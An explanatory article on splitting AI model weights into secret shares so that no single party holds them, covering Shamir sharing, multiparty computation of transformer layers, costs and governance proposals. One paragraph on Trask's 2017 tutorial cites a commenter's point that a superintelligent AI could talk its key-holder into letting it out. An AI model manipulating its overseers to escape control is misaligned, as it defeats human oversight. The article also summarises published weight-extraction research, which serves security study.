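# Secret-sharing AI model weights so that no single party holds them

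## Why an operator normally holds the weights, and what splitting them would change

Secret-sharing of model weights is a proposed way to run an AI model without any one organisation holding a readable copy of it. The weights are the numbers that training produces. RAND, the American research institute, uses the term to mean all of a model's learnable parameters in its report on securing model weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and anyone with the full set and enough hardware can run the model. Under the proposal, the developer would split each weight into pieces that look like random noise and give the pieces to independent organisations, the share holders. The share holders would run the model together by exchanging messages, without ever putting the pieces back together.

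Today a single operator, usually the developer or a cloud company working for it, holds the weights in readable form, mostly because of the arithmetic needed to run the model.

### What the machine has to read

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. In a linear layer, the machine multiplies the activations by a matrix of weights. Between linear layers, it applies nonlinear steps such as softmax (which turns scores into proportions), normalisation, and an activation function, which transforms the numbers in ways matrix multiplication can't. The machine repeats the whole process for each new word or piece of a word, so it needs the weights constantly.

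A model can't run on weights that are under ordinary encryption. Suppose one weight is 37 and the incoming activation is 3, so the machine needs their product, 111. If the disk holds the weight as the ciphertext 90,412, tripling it gives 271,236, which decrypts to garbage. The operator therefore has to decrypt the weight before multiplying. OpenAI, in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes weights as files that "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used". Encrypting the disk protects against someone who steals it but does little against someone inside the running system, and a popular model runs almost all the time.

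Anyone who can read the weights file can also copy it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call this the copy problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Whoever receives information controls what happens to it next, and usually no technical limit stops them from passing it on or misusing it. The weights could be misused by a hacker, an employee, or a government that orders the company to hand the file over. The operator itself could also retrain the model for a purpose that nobody else agreed to.

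### Why messaging is easier

End-to-end encrypted messaging looks like the obvious design to imitate. The sender's phone encrypts each message, the recipient's phone decrypts it, and the company's server in between has no key. A thief or a court that gets hold of the server gets ciphertext. This works because the server only relays messages, which it can do without decrypting them.

A model server has to compute with the weights, so it couldn't run the model if ordinary encryption kept it from reading them. There is also no good endpoint to move the keys to. A developer that keeps the key and runs the model on its own machines still holds the weights, while giving the key and the weights to every user's device would let every user copy the model.

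Cryptographers have worked for years on running models privately, but mostly without trying to hide the weights from the operator. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audits 62 published systems for transformers, the design behind today's language models. It distinguishes input privacy, which hides the user's text from the server, from model privacy, which hides the server's weights from the user; mutual privacy combines the two. All of these assume that the server has a model and the user has a question. Hiding the weights from the operator as well is a further requirement, which some of the same protocols can meet if the weights are split into shares, though Das and colleagues note that multiplying by the weights is then less efficient.

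### Splitting a number

To split the weight 37 from the earlier example, the developer picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 682, and gives it to holder A. Holder B gets the number that brings the total to 37 when counting wraps from 999 back to 0. That number is 355, because 682 + 355 = 1,037, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 37. In general, the shares of a weight *w* are *r* and *w* − *r* (mod *M*), where *r* is a random number from 0 to *M* − 1 and *M* is the number at which counting wraps to 0, here 1,000.

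A's share was a random number chosen independently of the weight, so it carries no information about the weight. B's share, 355, carries none either, because for every possible weight from 0 to 999, exactly one value of A's share would have left B with 355, and all of those values were equally likely.

This is secret sharing. Cutting 37 into a 3 and a 7 would tell the first holder that the weight is in the thirties, but one secret share reveals nothing about the weight. Even a holder with unlimited computing power learns nothing from it, because there is no key to guess, as there is in ordinary encryption. Real weights are fractions, many of them negative, so the developer first scales and rounds them to whole numbers and uses a far larger clock. Each holder stores a full-sized file of random numbers.

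*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a scheme that hides the secret as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 and gives each of *n* holders one other point on the curve. Any *k* points determine the curve, while *k* − 1 points leave every possible secret equally likely. Replicated three-party sharing writes the weight as the sum of three random-looking numbers and gives each of three holders a different two of them. Any two holders then have all three numbers, but one holder alone is always missing one.

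The threshold *k* is the number of holders who must pool their shares to recover the weights. It is two out of two in the example with A and B and two out of three in replicated sharing. In Shamir's scheme, the designer chooses it.

A high threshold makes the model harder to steal but easier to lose. If recovery takes every share, each holder has a veto, and losing one data centre to fire means losing the model. Shamir saw that vetoes could paralyse a group of mutually suspicious people and suggested setting *n* = 2*k* − 1 for robustness, where *n* is the number of shares and *k* is the threshold. With nine holders and a threshold of five, the secret is still recoverable after four shares are lost, and it stays safe even if thieves read four of the remaining five.

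### Computing on the pieces

Split weights are easier to store than to use. One of Shamir's examples is a company that signs its cheques digitally and requires three executives to approve each one. Any three of them insert their cards, each holding a share of the secret key, into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque, and destroys its copy. This works for cheques because the device needs the key only briefly. A model that answers questions all day would need the rebuilt weights all day, so whoever ran the device would hold them.

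So the shares have to stay separate while the model runs. This is easy for some operations. To multiply the shared 37 by a known 3, A triples 682 to get 2,046, which is 46 modulo 1,000, and B triples 355 to get 1,065, which is 65. The new shares add up to 111, the right answer, and neither holder has learned the weight.

The 3 cannot stay public, because anyone who saw enough inputs and outputs of a linear layer could solve for its weights. The activations therefore have to be split into shares too. Multiplying one shared number by another requires messages between the holders, as do the nonlinear steps. Protocols for doing this are called multiparty computation (MPC). In MPC, several parties compute a function on shared values and learn only the agreed output, which here is the model's answer. A round is an exchange of messages that must finish before the computation can continue. Some protocols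 also rely on a dealer, a helper that supplies matched random numbers in advance and must not collude with the other parties.

Some researchers use the term "secure multi-party computation" loosely. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) apply it to a design that gives each server one or more complete, readable layers of the model.

The main alternative is fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets a server add and multiply ciphertexts and still get a result that decrypts correctly. Under FHE, tripling the encrypted 37 would give an encrypted 111. One server can therefore do the whole computation without waiting for partners. But whoever holds the decryption key can read everything, so joint custody also requires threshold decryption, in which the key is split and several parties must cooperate to use it. According to Das and colleagues, MPC requires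 more round trips and bandwidth, while homomorphic encryption requires more computation.

A hardware enclave can also hide weights from an operator. It is a sealed region of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which an enclave held a model from Anthropic and secret test questions from the UK AI Safety Institute. An enclave's protection depends on trusting the chip maker rather than on splitting the weights into shares.

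All of these guarantees also depend on how the other parties behave. Semi-honest security protects against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Malicious security also protects against parties that send false values or otherwise break the rules, but it requires considerably more computation and communication. Most of the systems that Das and colleagues examined assume semi-honest parties. Protocols also differ in how many corrupted parties they tolerate. Many assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half are corrupted. Replicated sharing among three holders can therefore tolerate one corrupted holder, but two could combine their shares and read the weights.

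### Three tests

People can mean quite different things by "splitting the weights", so it helps to fix what a system would have to achieve.

1. **Storage:** the weights are never whole while the model sits on disk. Plain secret sharing passes.
2. **Running:** the weights are never whole while the model answers questions. Passing takes MPC, or FHE with a divided key.
3. **Training:** the weights are never whole while the model is learning. A developer that trains in the ordinary way and splits the result afterwards fails, because it once had the complete file.

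Even if the developer deletes its copy of the weights after training, nobody else can check that no second copy exists. The share holders would have to rely on the developer's word, which is the kind of trust the scheme was meant to replace.

Passing all of them would still not protect weights as well as end-to-end encryption protects messages. The relay company, the network operators and other outsiders can pool everything they have and still lack the key to a message. With secret-shared weights, some group of holders can always recover the weights, because the shares together determine them. Collusion here means any pooling of shares that reaches the threshold, whether the holders choose it, a government compels it, or a thief steals the shares. The cryptography cannot prevent this or reliably detect it, since holders can copy their files onto one disk without sending any messages through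 the protocol. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) states that MPC gives perfect guarantees as long as the parties do not collude.

Splitting the weights replaces trust in one operator with trust that several holders will not combine their shares. This can be a large gain, because a thief has to succeed in several places, a legal order served on one holder yields only random-looking data, and no holder with fewer shares than the threshold can take the model away and retrain it alone. The gain is close to nothing if the supposedly independent holders are subsidiaries of one company.

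### Where the idea came from

The cryptography is decades old, but its use on a model's own weights is more recent. In March 2017 Andrew Trask, writing as iamtrask (2017), published a tutorial on training a neural network on unencrypted data while keeping its weights encrypted throughout. Trask used homomorphic encryption and replaced the nonlinear step with a short polynomial. The tutorial built a toy network for a simple logic function, then one that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

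Trask hoped that encrypting a neural network would let developers train valuable models on machines they did not trust, without fear of theft. He also hoped it might keep a superintelligent AI harmless, because its predictions would be unreadable until a human with the key chose to decrypt them. In a LessWrong discussion of *Building Safe A.I*, a commenter objected that a superintelligence could probably talk the human into letting it out. That is a serious problem for the second hope but does not affect the first. Trask's scheme keeps the readable weights from the machine, but it does not provide joint custody, because a single person holds the key and can unlock the whole network.

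Later that year, Morten Dahl's *Private Image Analysis with MPC* (2017) described the multiparty version, in which training runs on protected data and nobody sees the individual records or the learned parameters. Dahl was concerned with privacy, because people might contribute health data more readily if the risk of exposure were lower. In 2018 Trask gave a talk on "multiowner governed" AI, listed by the conference organiser O'Reilly, and demonstrated training in which both the data and the model stayed encrypted.

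In December 2018, Martic and colleagues, a mostly DeepMind group that included Trask, asked whether two or more parties could train a model together so that each must consent to every forward pass (a run of the model) and every backward pass (the step that works out how to adjust the weights). They named homomorphic encryption and MPC as the existing techniques but judged both far too computationally demanding for training large networks. They proposed giving each party different layers instead, which gives weaker protection.

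Writers on AI governance then gave reasons to share control of a model. Bluemke and colleagues pointed out that partners who pool their data, computing power or researchers may want shared control to make sure they all profit from the result. A company might also share control with an outside body to show that it complies with a law, because that body would then know how and when the model is used.

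*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes the full proposal. A model's creator could split each parameter into shares and distribute them, so that training or running the model requires every party's agreement. Alternatively, the creator could encrypt the model so that reading its results requires all the parties' keys. The paper lists this as an open problem, says that even the best encrypted deep learning is about a hundred times slower than unencrypted, and calls for proofs of concept.

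The most concrete political version is for a hypothetical international project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggested distributing encrypted chunks of the weights. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the idea. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine countries on its list. The newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's scheme or something similar for the split.

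Forethought's plan would split the weights "if technically feasible", to guard against defection by the United States, which might, for example, take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. Splitting the stored weights would protect against this only until they are unlocked. The plan as described covers storing and unlocking the weights. Once six countries have agreed to unlock them, the data centres run on readable weights, and half of those data centres are on American soil. From then on, the main safeguard would have to be the kill switches that the plan also gives the leaders of every founding country. For the split to keep protecting the weights after that point, the countries would have to run the model on the shares themselves.

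## How a transformer runs on secret-shared weights

To run a model without rebuilding its weights, the share holders have to carry out every step on numbers that none of them can read. LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, is a good example because it is small and cryptographers have already run it this way. The model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list through 32 layers with the same structure.

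The first half of a layer is attention, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it. The model normalises the token's list of numbers and multiplies it by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query by the key of every token so far, turns the resulting scores into proportions with softmax, and averages the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the original list.

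The second half is the feed-forward network. The model normalises the list again and multiplies the result separately by two matrices with 11,008 outputs each. It applies an activation function to one set of outputs, then multiplies the two sets together entry by entry. A last matrix reduces the product to 4,096 numbers, which the model again adds to the list.

Each holder can add its own shares without sending anything to the others. Every other operation needs further cryptography, and matrix multiplications are easier to handle than the rest.

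### From fractions to whole numbers

The developer turns fractional weights into whole numbers with fixed-point encoding, multiplying every weight by the same power of two and rounding. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) uses 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. Its arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, because a 64-bit processor does this automatically by dropping any higher bits.

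The upper half of the clock represents negative numbers. On a clock of 256, for example, 251 represents −5. The top binary digit of a value therefore gives its sign, which matters later for comparisons.

More binary places after the point give more precision but leave less room for large values. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the first to run LLaMA-7B under MPC, used 18 places, while *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) used five.

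### Multiplying a weight by an activation

Suppose holders A and B have shares of a weight *w* = 7 and an activation *x* = 5, and each pair of shares adds up to the original value modulo 100. A has 62 for *w* and 81 for *x*, and B has 45 and 24. The product *wx* is (62 + 45) × (81 + 24) modulo 100. A can compute 62 × 81 alone and B can compute 45 × 24 alone, but the cross terms 62 × 24 and 45 × 81 each need one number from A and one from B.

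The usual solution is a Beaver triple. Before the computation starts, a dealer picks random numbers *a* and *b*, works out *c* = *a* × *b*, and splits each of the three into shares for the holders. Suppose *a* = 11 and *b* = 30, so *c* is 330, or 30 on the clock. Each holder subtracts its share of *a* from its share of the weight and its share of *b* from its share of the activation, then sends the two results to the other. Both holders add the matching results and learn *w* − *a* = 96 and *x* − *b* = 75.

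| | Holder A | Holder B | Total on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Activation *x* | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| Random *a* | 50 | 61 | 11 |
| Random *b* | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| *c* = *a* × *b* | 93 | 37 | 30 |
| Opened *w* − *a* | 12 | 84 | 96 |
| Opened *x* − *b* | 61 | 14 | 75 |
| Share of *w* × *x* | 63 | 72 | 35 |

The last row follows from an identity:

*w* × *x* = *c* + (*w* − *a*) × *b* + (*x* − *b*) × *a* + (*w* − *a*) × (*x* − *b*)

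With the numbers filled in, this is 30 + 96 × 30 + 75 × 11 + 96 × 75 = 10,935, which is 35 on the clock. Each holder puts its own shares of *a*, *b* and *c* into the formula, so nobody computes that sum in the open. Only A adds the final term, because both holders know it and it should count once. A ends up with 63 and B with 72, which are valid shares of 35.

The opened value, 96, reveals nothing about the weight as long as *a* stays secret, for the same reason that a single share reveals nothing. But the dealer knows that *a* is 11, so a dealer who colluded with either holder could add 11 to 96 and recover the weight. A two-holder system with a dealer can therefore fail this way as well as by A and B pooling their shares. The holders also can't reuse *a* to mask a different weight, because subtracting the two opened values would reveal the difference between the weights.

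The method also works for matrices, with random matrices *A* and *B* and their product *C* replacing the single numbers. The masked weight matrix has as many entries as the model has weights, so sending it for every token would require too much communication. Because the weights don't change, the holders can open the masked weights once, reuse *A*, and have the dealer supply only a new *B* and *C* for each token. Tang and colleagues describe a version for any number of parties that stays secure as long as at least one of them is uncorrupted.

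### Three holders without a dealer

With replicated sharing, three holders can multiply without a dealer. The developer writes the weight as *w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ and the activation as *x*₀ + *x*₁ + *x*₂, and each holder has two of the three pieces of each. Multiplying the sums out gives nine small products, and for every one of them, some holder has both factors. Holder 0, for instance, has pieces 0 and 1, so it computes

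*w*₀*x*₀ + *w*₁*x*₀ + *w*₀*x*₁

and the other two cover the remaining six products in the same pattern.

Each holder now has one number, and the three numbers add up to *w* × *x*. To restore the replicated form, in which two holders have each piece, each holder adds a random mask to its number and sends the result to a neighbour. The mask prevents the neighbour from learning anything from the result. The three masks sum to zero, so they don't change the total, and the holders can generate them from random seeds they exchanged at setup.

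Each output of a linear layer is a sum of thousands of products. In replicated sharing, each holder can add up its part of those products before sending anything, so it sends one number per output, regardless of how many weights were used to compute that output. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has almost 17 million weights, each holder sends only 4,096 numbers of 8 bytes each, or about 33 kilobytes.

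In each layer of LLaMA-7B, the four attention matrices have 4,096 outputs each, the two wide feed-forward matrices have 11,008 each, and the last matrix has 4,096. That makes 42,496 outputs per layer and 1.36 million across the 32 layers. At 8 bytes per output, a holder sends about 11 megabytes per token.

The drawback is a lower threshold. Two corrupted holders are enough to expose the weights, while a Beaver-triple system with three computing parties protects them against two if the dealer is honest. Both methods as described here offer only semi-honest security.

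### Rounding, and how it goes wrong

Multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of places after the point, just as 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 has two decimal places. The holders have to drop the extra places after every multiplication, a step called truncation, or the values would soon exceed the modulus and wrap around.

With two holders, each can trim its own share without sending a message. Suppose numbers wrap around at 1,000,000 and a product of 3 is stored as 30,000, with four decimal places. The holders want to store it as 300, with two. Say A has 750,000 and B has 280,000. A drops its last two digits and gets 7,500. B subtracts its share from 1,000,000, drops the last two digits, and makes the result negative, which gives −7,200. The new shares add up to 300. With other shares, the last digit of the sum may be off by one, which is harmless.

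Now suppose A's random share is 10,000 and B's is 20,000. The same steps give A 100 and B −9,800, so the total is −9,700, which stands for −97 instead of 3. This happens whenever A's share is less than the value itself, about 3% of the time on this small clock.

Failures are much rarer on a 64-bit clock. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the chance at about |*x*| × 2⁻³¹ for a product of size *x* with 16 fractional places. For a product of size 1, that is one in two billion, but a failure shifts the result by about four billion. LLaMA-7B has 1.36 million linear outputs per token. If they were all around 1 in size, two holders using this shortcut would get a failure about every 1,600 tokens, which is too often for long documents. Larger values would fail more often. Exact truncation methods avoid the failures but add messages to every product. In the protocols that Tang and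 colleagues use, truncation already takes its own round of communication.

### Heavier arithmetic and larger files

Graphics processors (GPUs) made large models practical, but they are poorly suited to this arithmetic. Their fastest circuits multiply floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, and Pentyala and colleagues note that GPUs have no fast way to multiply matrices of 64-bit integers. A 64-bit floating-point number keeps only the leading 53 binary digits of a result and rounds off the rest, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³.

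Ordinary inference tolerates such rounding, but here it would ruin the result. The product of two random 64-bit shares can be up to 128 bits long. Arithmetic modulo 2^64 keeps only the lowest 64 bits, which are the ones floating point discards.

The workaround, which Pentyala and colleagues take from an earlier system called CryptGPU, is long multiplication. The machine splits every share into four 16-bit pieces and multiplies the pieces pairwise. Six of the sixteen products are multiples of 2^64, so the machine can skip them because the arithmetic wraps around at 2^64. The other ten are exact in floating point as long as the machine adds up fewer than about two million products at a time, and LLaMA-7B never needs more than 11,008. A variant splits shares into eight 8-bit pieces to use the fast integer circuits, but it needs 36 products instead of ten.

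Tang and colleagues calculate that the protocols themselves also need two to three times as many multiplications as ordinary inference. One matrix product in ordinary inference can therefore become 20 or 30 in a format that GPUs handle much more slowly.

Secret sharing also makes the model's files larger. Shares are random numbers spread across the full 64-bit range, so a holder can't compress them or store them at the 8 bits that are often enough for a readable weight. In replicated sharing, each holder keeps two 8-byte pieces per weight. A model with a trillion weights therefore takes 16 terabytes per holder and 48 terabytes across all three, compared with about 1 terabyte for the readable model at 8 bits per weight.

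### Why the activations have to stay hidden

All of this would take far less computation and communication if the holders could see the activations. The weights would still be in shares, but multiplying a secret weight by a public activation takes no messages, and each holder could compute an ordinary softmax on its own. If the prompts are public, hiding the activations might seem excessive.

Anyone who can see the activations can work out the weights. Suppose one output of a linear layer is *w*₁ times the first input plus *w*₂ times the second. If inputs 1 and 2 produce 15, and inputs 3 and 1 produce 25, then *w*₁ must be 7 and *w*₂ must be 4. A layer with 4,096 inputs has 4,096 unknown weights per output, and 4,096 independent examples determine them all. Each token supplies one example for every layer, so a few long documents could be enough to solve for most of the model.

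Several systems hide the weights in the linear layers but show the user the activations in a random order, so that the user's machine can do the nonlinear steps in the clear. This made them tens of times faster. The shuffling looked safe because even a list of 100 numbers has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to guess the order. They sent queries that produced almost identical activations, so each number in one shuffled list was easy to match to its counterpart in the next. Small random truncation errors supplied the slight differences they needed. After putting the lists in a common order, they solved for the weights. The recovered rows and columns were shuffled, but the copy computes the same function. They recovered close copies of weights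 from two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about a dollar in queries. Under joint custody, the attacker could be one of the share holders, who would see every user's activations and wouldn't have to pay for queries.

Copying what a model has learned on top of public weights can take much less data. Xie and colleagues studied a secret adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a public language model. From the opened activations of a single batch of 32 examples, they fitted a copy that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. This suggests that opening activations only occasionally would be a poor compromise, although it doesn't show that 32 examples would expose a whole secret model, because the rest of this model was public.

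So every activation has to stay in shares, and the nonlinear steps have to run on the shares too.

### Comparing numbers that nobody can see

Most nonlinear steps depend on comparisons, and comparing two numbers means finding the sign of their difference. No holder can tell the sign from its own share. Suppose the shares are added modulo 256 and A holds 201. The value is 5 if B holds 60, but −5 if B holds 50.

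The sign depends on what carries over when the two shares are added digit by digit. The older method converts the shares into shares of individual bits and runs the addition as a circuit, with messages at each step. A simple circuit processes the bits one at a time and takes around 64 rounds. Faster circuits take fewer rounds but send more data. Xie and colleagues reduce the data sent by using shorter shares for comparisons when they know the value is small. Using 16-bit shares cuts a comparison's traffic to about a fifth.

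A newer method, function secret sharing, splits a function instead of a number. A dealer splits the function into two keys, neither of which reveals it alone. Each holder applies its key to the same public input, and the two results add up to the function's value.

Pentyala and colleagues illustrate this with the function "is the input below 6?" for inputs from 0 to 7. Its table of answers has six ones (yes) followed by two zeros (no). The dealer secret-shares each entry, giving each holder a column of random-looking numbers. For the input 5, one holder reads 3 from its column and the other reads 254. These add up to 257, which is 1 modulo 256, so the answer is yes. Neither holder can find the threshold from its own column.

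The input has to be public, though, and activations are secret. The dealer therefore also picks a random mask *r*, gives the holders shares of it, and builds the keys around it. The holders open *x* + *r*, which looks random, and use their keys to compare it with the secret *r*. Say *r* = 100. If *x* is −5, the opened number is 95. That is below 100, so subtracting the mask takes the result below zero and *x* is negative. If *x* is 5 they open 105, and *x* is positive. (When the mask or the opened number lies in the upper half of the clock, the holders correct for the top digits.)

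A table for 63-bit inputs would have 2⁶³ entries, so real systems compress it into a key of about a kilobyte, which describes a path through a tree with 63 levels. Each holder walks down the tree on its own machine without sending messages. In the network that Pentyala and colleagues built to predict whether a drug binds to a protein, each prediction takes 12,624 comparisons. Each server sends about half a megabyte per prediction with function secret sharing, compared with 13.2 megabytes with the digit-by-digit method.

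The extra work falls to the dealer, who must generate a fresh mask and key for every comparison, because reusing a mask would reveal the difference between two activations. Das and colleagues report that SIGMA, a system that runs language models this way, needs 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys for a single query to models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The dealer also knows all the masks, so a dealer working with one holder could read the activations and then solve for the weights. The holders can generate the keys jointly without a dealer, but this takes more work.

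### Normalisation, softmax and the activation function

Normalisation rescales a token's list so that its numbers have a standard spread. The holders square the numbers, add up the squares, and multiply the list by one over the square root of the result. They can only add and multiply shares, so they approximate the root, for instance with Newton's method. To find one over the square root of *s*, they start from a guess *y* and repeatedly replace it with *y*(3 − *sy*²)/2. For *s* = 4, a guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472, then 0.498, close to the true value of 0.5. Each step takes three multiplications in a row, and each multiplication needs at least one round. Dong and colleagues compute the root once per list and reuse it for every entry.

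Softmax needs more steps. The holders find the largest score, subtract it from every score, raise *e* to the power of each result, and divide each of those values by their sum. To find the largest score, they compare scores in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one is left. A thousand scores require ten levels of comparison, or 30 rounds of communication if each comparison and selection takes three, as in Pentyala and colleagues' protocol.

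After the subtraction every score is zero or negative, which makes the exponential easier. Dong and colleagues use

*e*ˣ ≈ (1 + *x*/32)³²

which takes one division by a power of two and five squarings. For *x* = −1 it gives 0.362, and the true value is 0.368. Below −14 they set the answer to zero, because the true value would be too small for their 18 binary places. They also replace the many divisions with a single reciprocal and one multiplication per score.

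The activation function in the feed-forward network is a smooth curve. The GPT-2 models use GeLU, and LLaMA uses a similar curve. GeLU is almost zero for inputs below −4 and almost equal to the input above 3. Between those values, Dong and colleagues approximate it with two polynomials, one of degree three and one of degree six, with a maximum error of 0.014.

The holders mustn't know which piece applies to an input, so they can't compute only that piece, as a normal program would. Instead, they compute both polynomials for every input, multiply each piece by a secret bit that is 1 for the right piece and 0 for the others, and add the results. In LLaMA-7B they do this 352,256 times per token, once for each of the 11,008 outputs in each of the 32 layers. The gate multiplies the two sets of outputs together, which adds one ordinary shared multiplication for each pair.

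These approximations seem to do little harm. Dong and colleagues compared their system with the original models on language tests, and the scores differed by at most 0.011. In their LLaMA-7B example, the system generated the same tokens as the unprotected model.

Some earlier systems replaced the curves with simpler functions that use as little as a tenth of the resources, but this changes the model's behaviour, so the developer has to retrain it. Careless substitutions can ruin a model. The efficiency tests of MPCFormer, an earlier system, used a simpler kind of normalisation. When Dong and colleagues made the same swap in an unencrypted language model, its score on a grammar test fell from 0.616 to −0.020, which is no better than guessing.

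### Remembering earlier tokens

Attention uses the keys and values of all previous tokens to generate each new one. An ordinary server stores these in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. Keys and values are outputs of linear layers, so the cache has to stay in shares too.

The holders can keep the key-value cache without exchanging messages, because shares stay valid for as long as they are stored. For LLaMA-7B, the cache grows by 262,144 numbers per token. With replicated 64-bit shares, each holder stores 4.2 megabytes per token, eight times what an ordinary server needs at 16 bits per number.

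The traffic also grows with the length of the text. LLaMA-7B runs attention 32 times in parallel in every layer, so generating a token after a thousand others requires about a million attention scores, each with its own exponential. Researchers in private inference have only recently begun to work on this problem. Das and colleagues list generation with encrypted caches as one of the new directions of 2026, and point out that older benchmarks, in which a model classifies a text once, don't capture the overhead of generating tokens one after another.

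### Choosing an expert in secret

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. A model can then have a trillion weights but use only a fraction of them to process a token.

The router's choice of experts depends on the token, so anyone who sees the choice learns something about the user's text. The choice also depends on the router's weights, so a long record of choices would reveal something about them. The safe and simple solution is to run every expert and discard the unwanted results, but this loses the reduction in computation that experts were meant to provide.

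*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs only the expert with the highest router score. The parties compute the scores, find the highest in secret, and turn the choice into a list of encrypted bits with a single 1. The server multiplies each expert's weights by the matching bit and adds the results. The other experts are multiplied by 0, so the sum is an encrypted copy of the chosen expert, which the parties then run. With this method, making a model 63 times larger increased its running time only 15-fold.

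In SecMoE, however, the server holds the weights in plaintext, so it can do the addition without sending anything. Share holders could not, because under replicated sharing each holder would have to send one number for every weight in the copy, or 800 megabytes per layer for an expert with 100 million weights.

The holders would do better to multiply the token's list by each secret bit, which turns it into zeros for every expert except the chosen one, and then run all the experts as one very wide matrix. The zeros contribute nothing, so the output is the chosen expert's. This needs far fewer messages, but every holder still has to multiply by every expert's weights, so a mixture of experts would lose much of its computational advantage under joint custody.

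In *CryptoMoE*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead give every expert the same amount of work whatever the router decides, so the amount of work reveals nothing. This should help most when the system handles many tokens together, as when it reads a prompt. With a single new token, equal work would mean running every expert. The largest model they tested has 16.4 billion weights and uses about 2.8 billion of them per token.

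### Picking the next token

After the last layer, a final matrix gives a score to each of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA's vocabulary. If the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, the holders need another tournament to find it, with 31,999 comparisons in 15 levels. If the model chooses with some randomness, the holders can add noise from a suitable distribution to the scores before the tournament, as long as no holder knows the noise. They could skip the tournament by sending the user all the scores, but those reveal more about the model than the chosen token does.

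The chosen token then becomes part of the model's next input. This requires looking up the token's row in a table of weights that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If the token is secret, Dong and colleagues' system compares it with every entry in the vocabulary to produce a list of secret bits with a single 1, then multiplies the table by that list. If the holders may know the text, each looks up its own share of the row. Public prompts save some work, but the row stays secret because it consists of weights.

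### Where the traffic comes from

For LLaMA-7B, the linear layers need about 11 megabytes of communication per holder per token. Dong and colleagues' whole system moved 1.794 gigabytes to read an eight-token prompt and produce one token, and 3.857 gigabytes to produce two. The second token therefore added about 2.1 gigabytes, the same per-token figure Das and colleagues use.

That may overstate the traffic a single token requires. When Dong and colleagues lengthened the prompt from four tokens to eight, the traffic rose from 0.907 to 1.794 gigabytes, or about 0.22 gigabytes per extra token. At that rate, nine tokens would require 2.0 gigabytes. The system seems to have rerun the whole text to produce the second token, when a cache would have let it run only the newest one.

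Dong and colleagues don't say whether their figures cover one party or all three. Even at 0.22 gigabytes per token, the linear layers would account for only 5% to 15% of the traffic, and at 2.1 gigabytes they would account for less than 2%. The nonlinear steps account for nearly all the rest, though they involve very little arithmetic when a model runs without secret sharing.

Network traffic accounts for only part of the running time. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which nonlinear layers took 75% to 90% of the running time. Tang and colleagues, who ran the matrix arithmetic on GPUs, found that matrix multiplication took 36% to 51% of the time and 67% to 86% of the energy.

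## What it costs to serve a large model with multiparty computation

Researchers have run models as large as LLaMA-7B on secret shares, but slowly. Pentyala and colleagues break the running time into three parts:

time = computation + (rounds × delay per round) + (bytes sent ÷ bandwidth)

The delay per round is how long a holder waits for a message from another holder, and it depends mostly on the distance between them. Bandwidth is the amount of data their link carries per second. At 1 gigabit per second, a megabyte takes 8 milliseconds to send. Faster processors shorten the computation but not the delay or the transfer time.

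The drug-binding system that Pentyala and colleagues built averages under 10 milliseconds per prediction, but its model is small, both servers can read the weights, the servers process predictions in large batches, and the timing excludes the dealer's preparation. A system for joint custody of a large model would have none of these advantages, except perhaps the large batches.

### Why published timings are hard to compare

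Das and colleagues examined how many published timings can be fairly compared. For each of 62 papers from 2022 to 2026, they recorded the size and type of the model, what the system hides and from whom, how the parties might misbehave, whether the system alters the model, what network it uses, and what the timing includes. They then checked all 1,891 pairs of papers on eight points. A pair passes only if the two records agree on every point, and a missing fact counts as unknown.

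Only one pair of papers met every requirement for comparison. In 395 pairs, the two papers had tested compatible workloads, and in 277 of those they were also equally faithful to the original model. Requiring the same parties, secrets and resource accounting left 58 pairs. The remaining requirements eliminated all but Euston and NEXUS, two systems based on homomorphic encryption, which match because one team deliberately reimplemented the other's system. The two papers still differ on whether the total time includes the user's own preparation.

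The figure of 1 in 1,891 is a little too harsh. Many pairs differ by design, such as a two-party text classifier and a three-party chatbot. Das and colleagues also assigned the labels by hand, and some were judgement calls. But even when they counted every unknown as a match, only 93 pairs passed.

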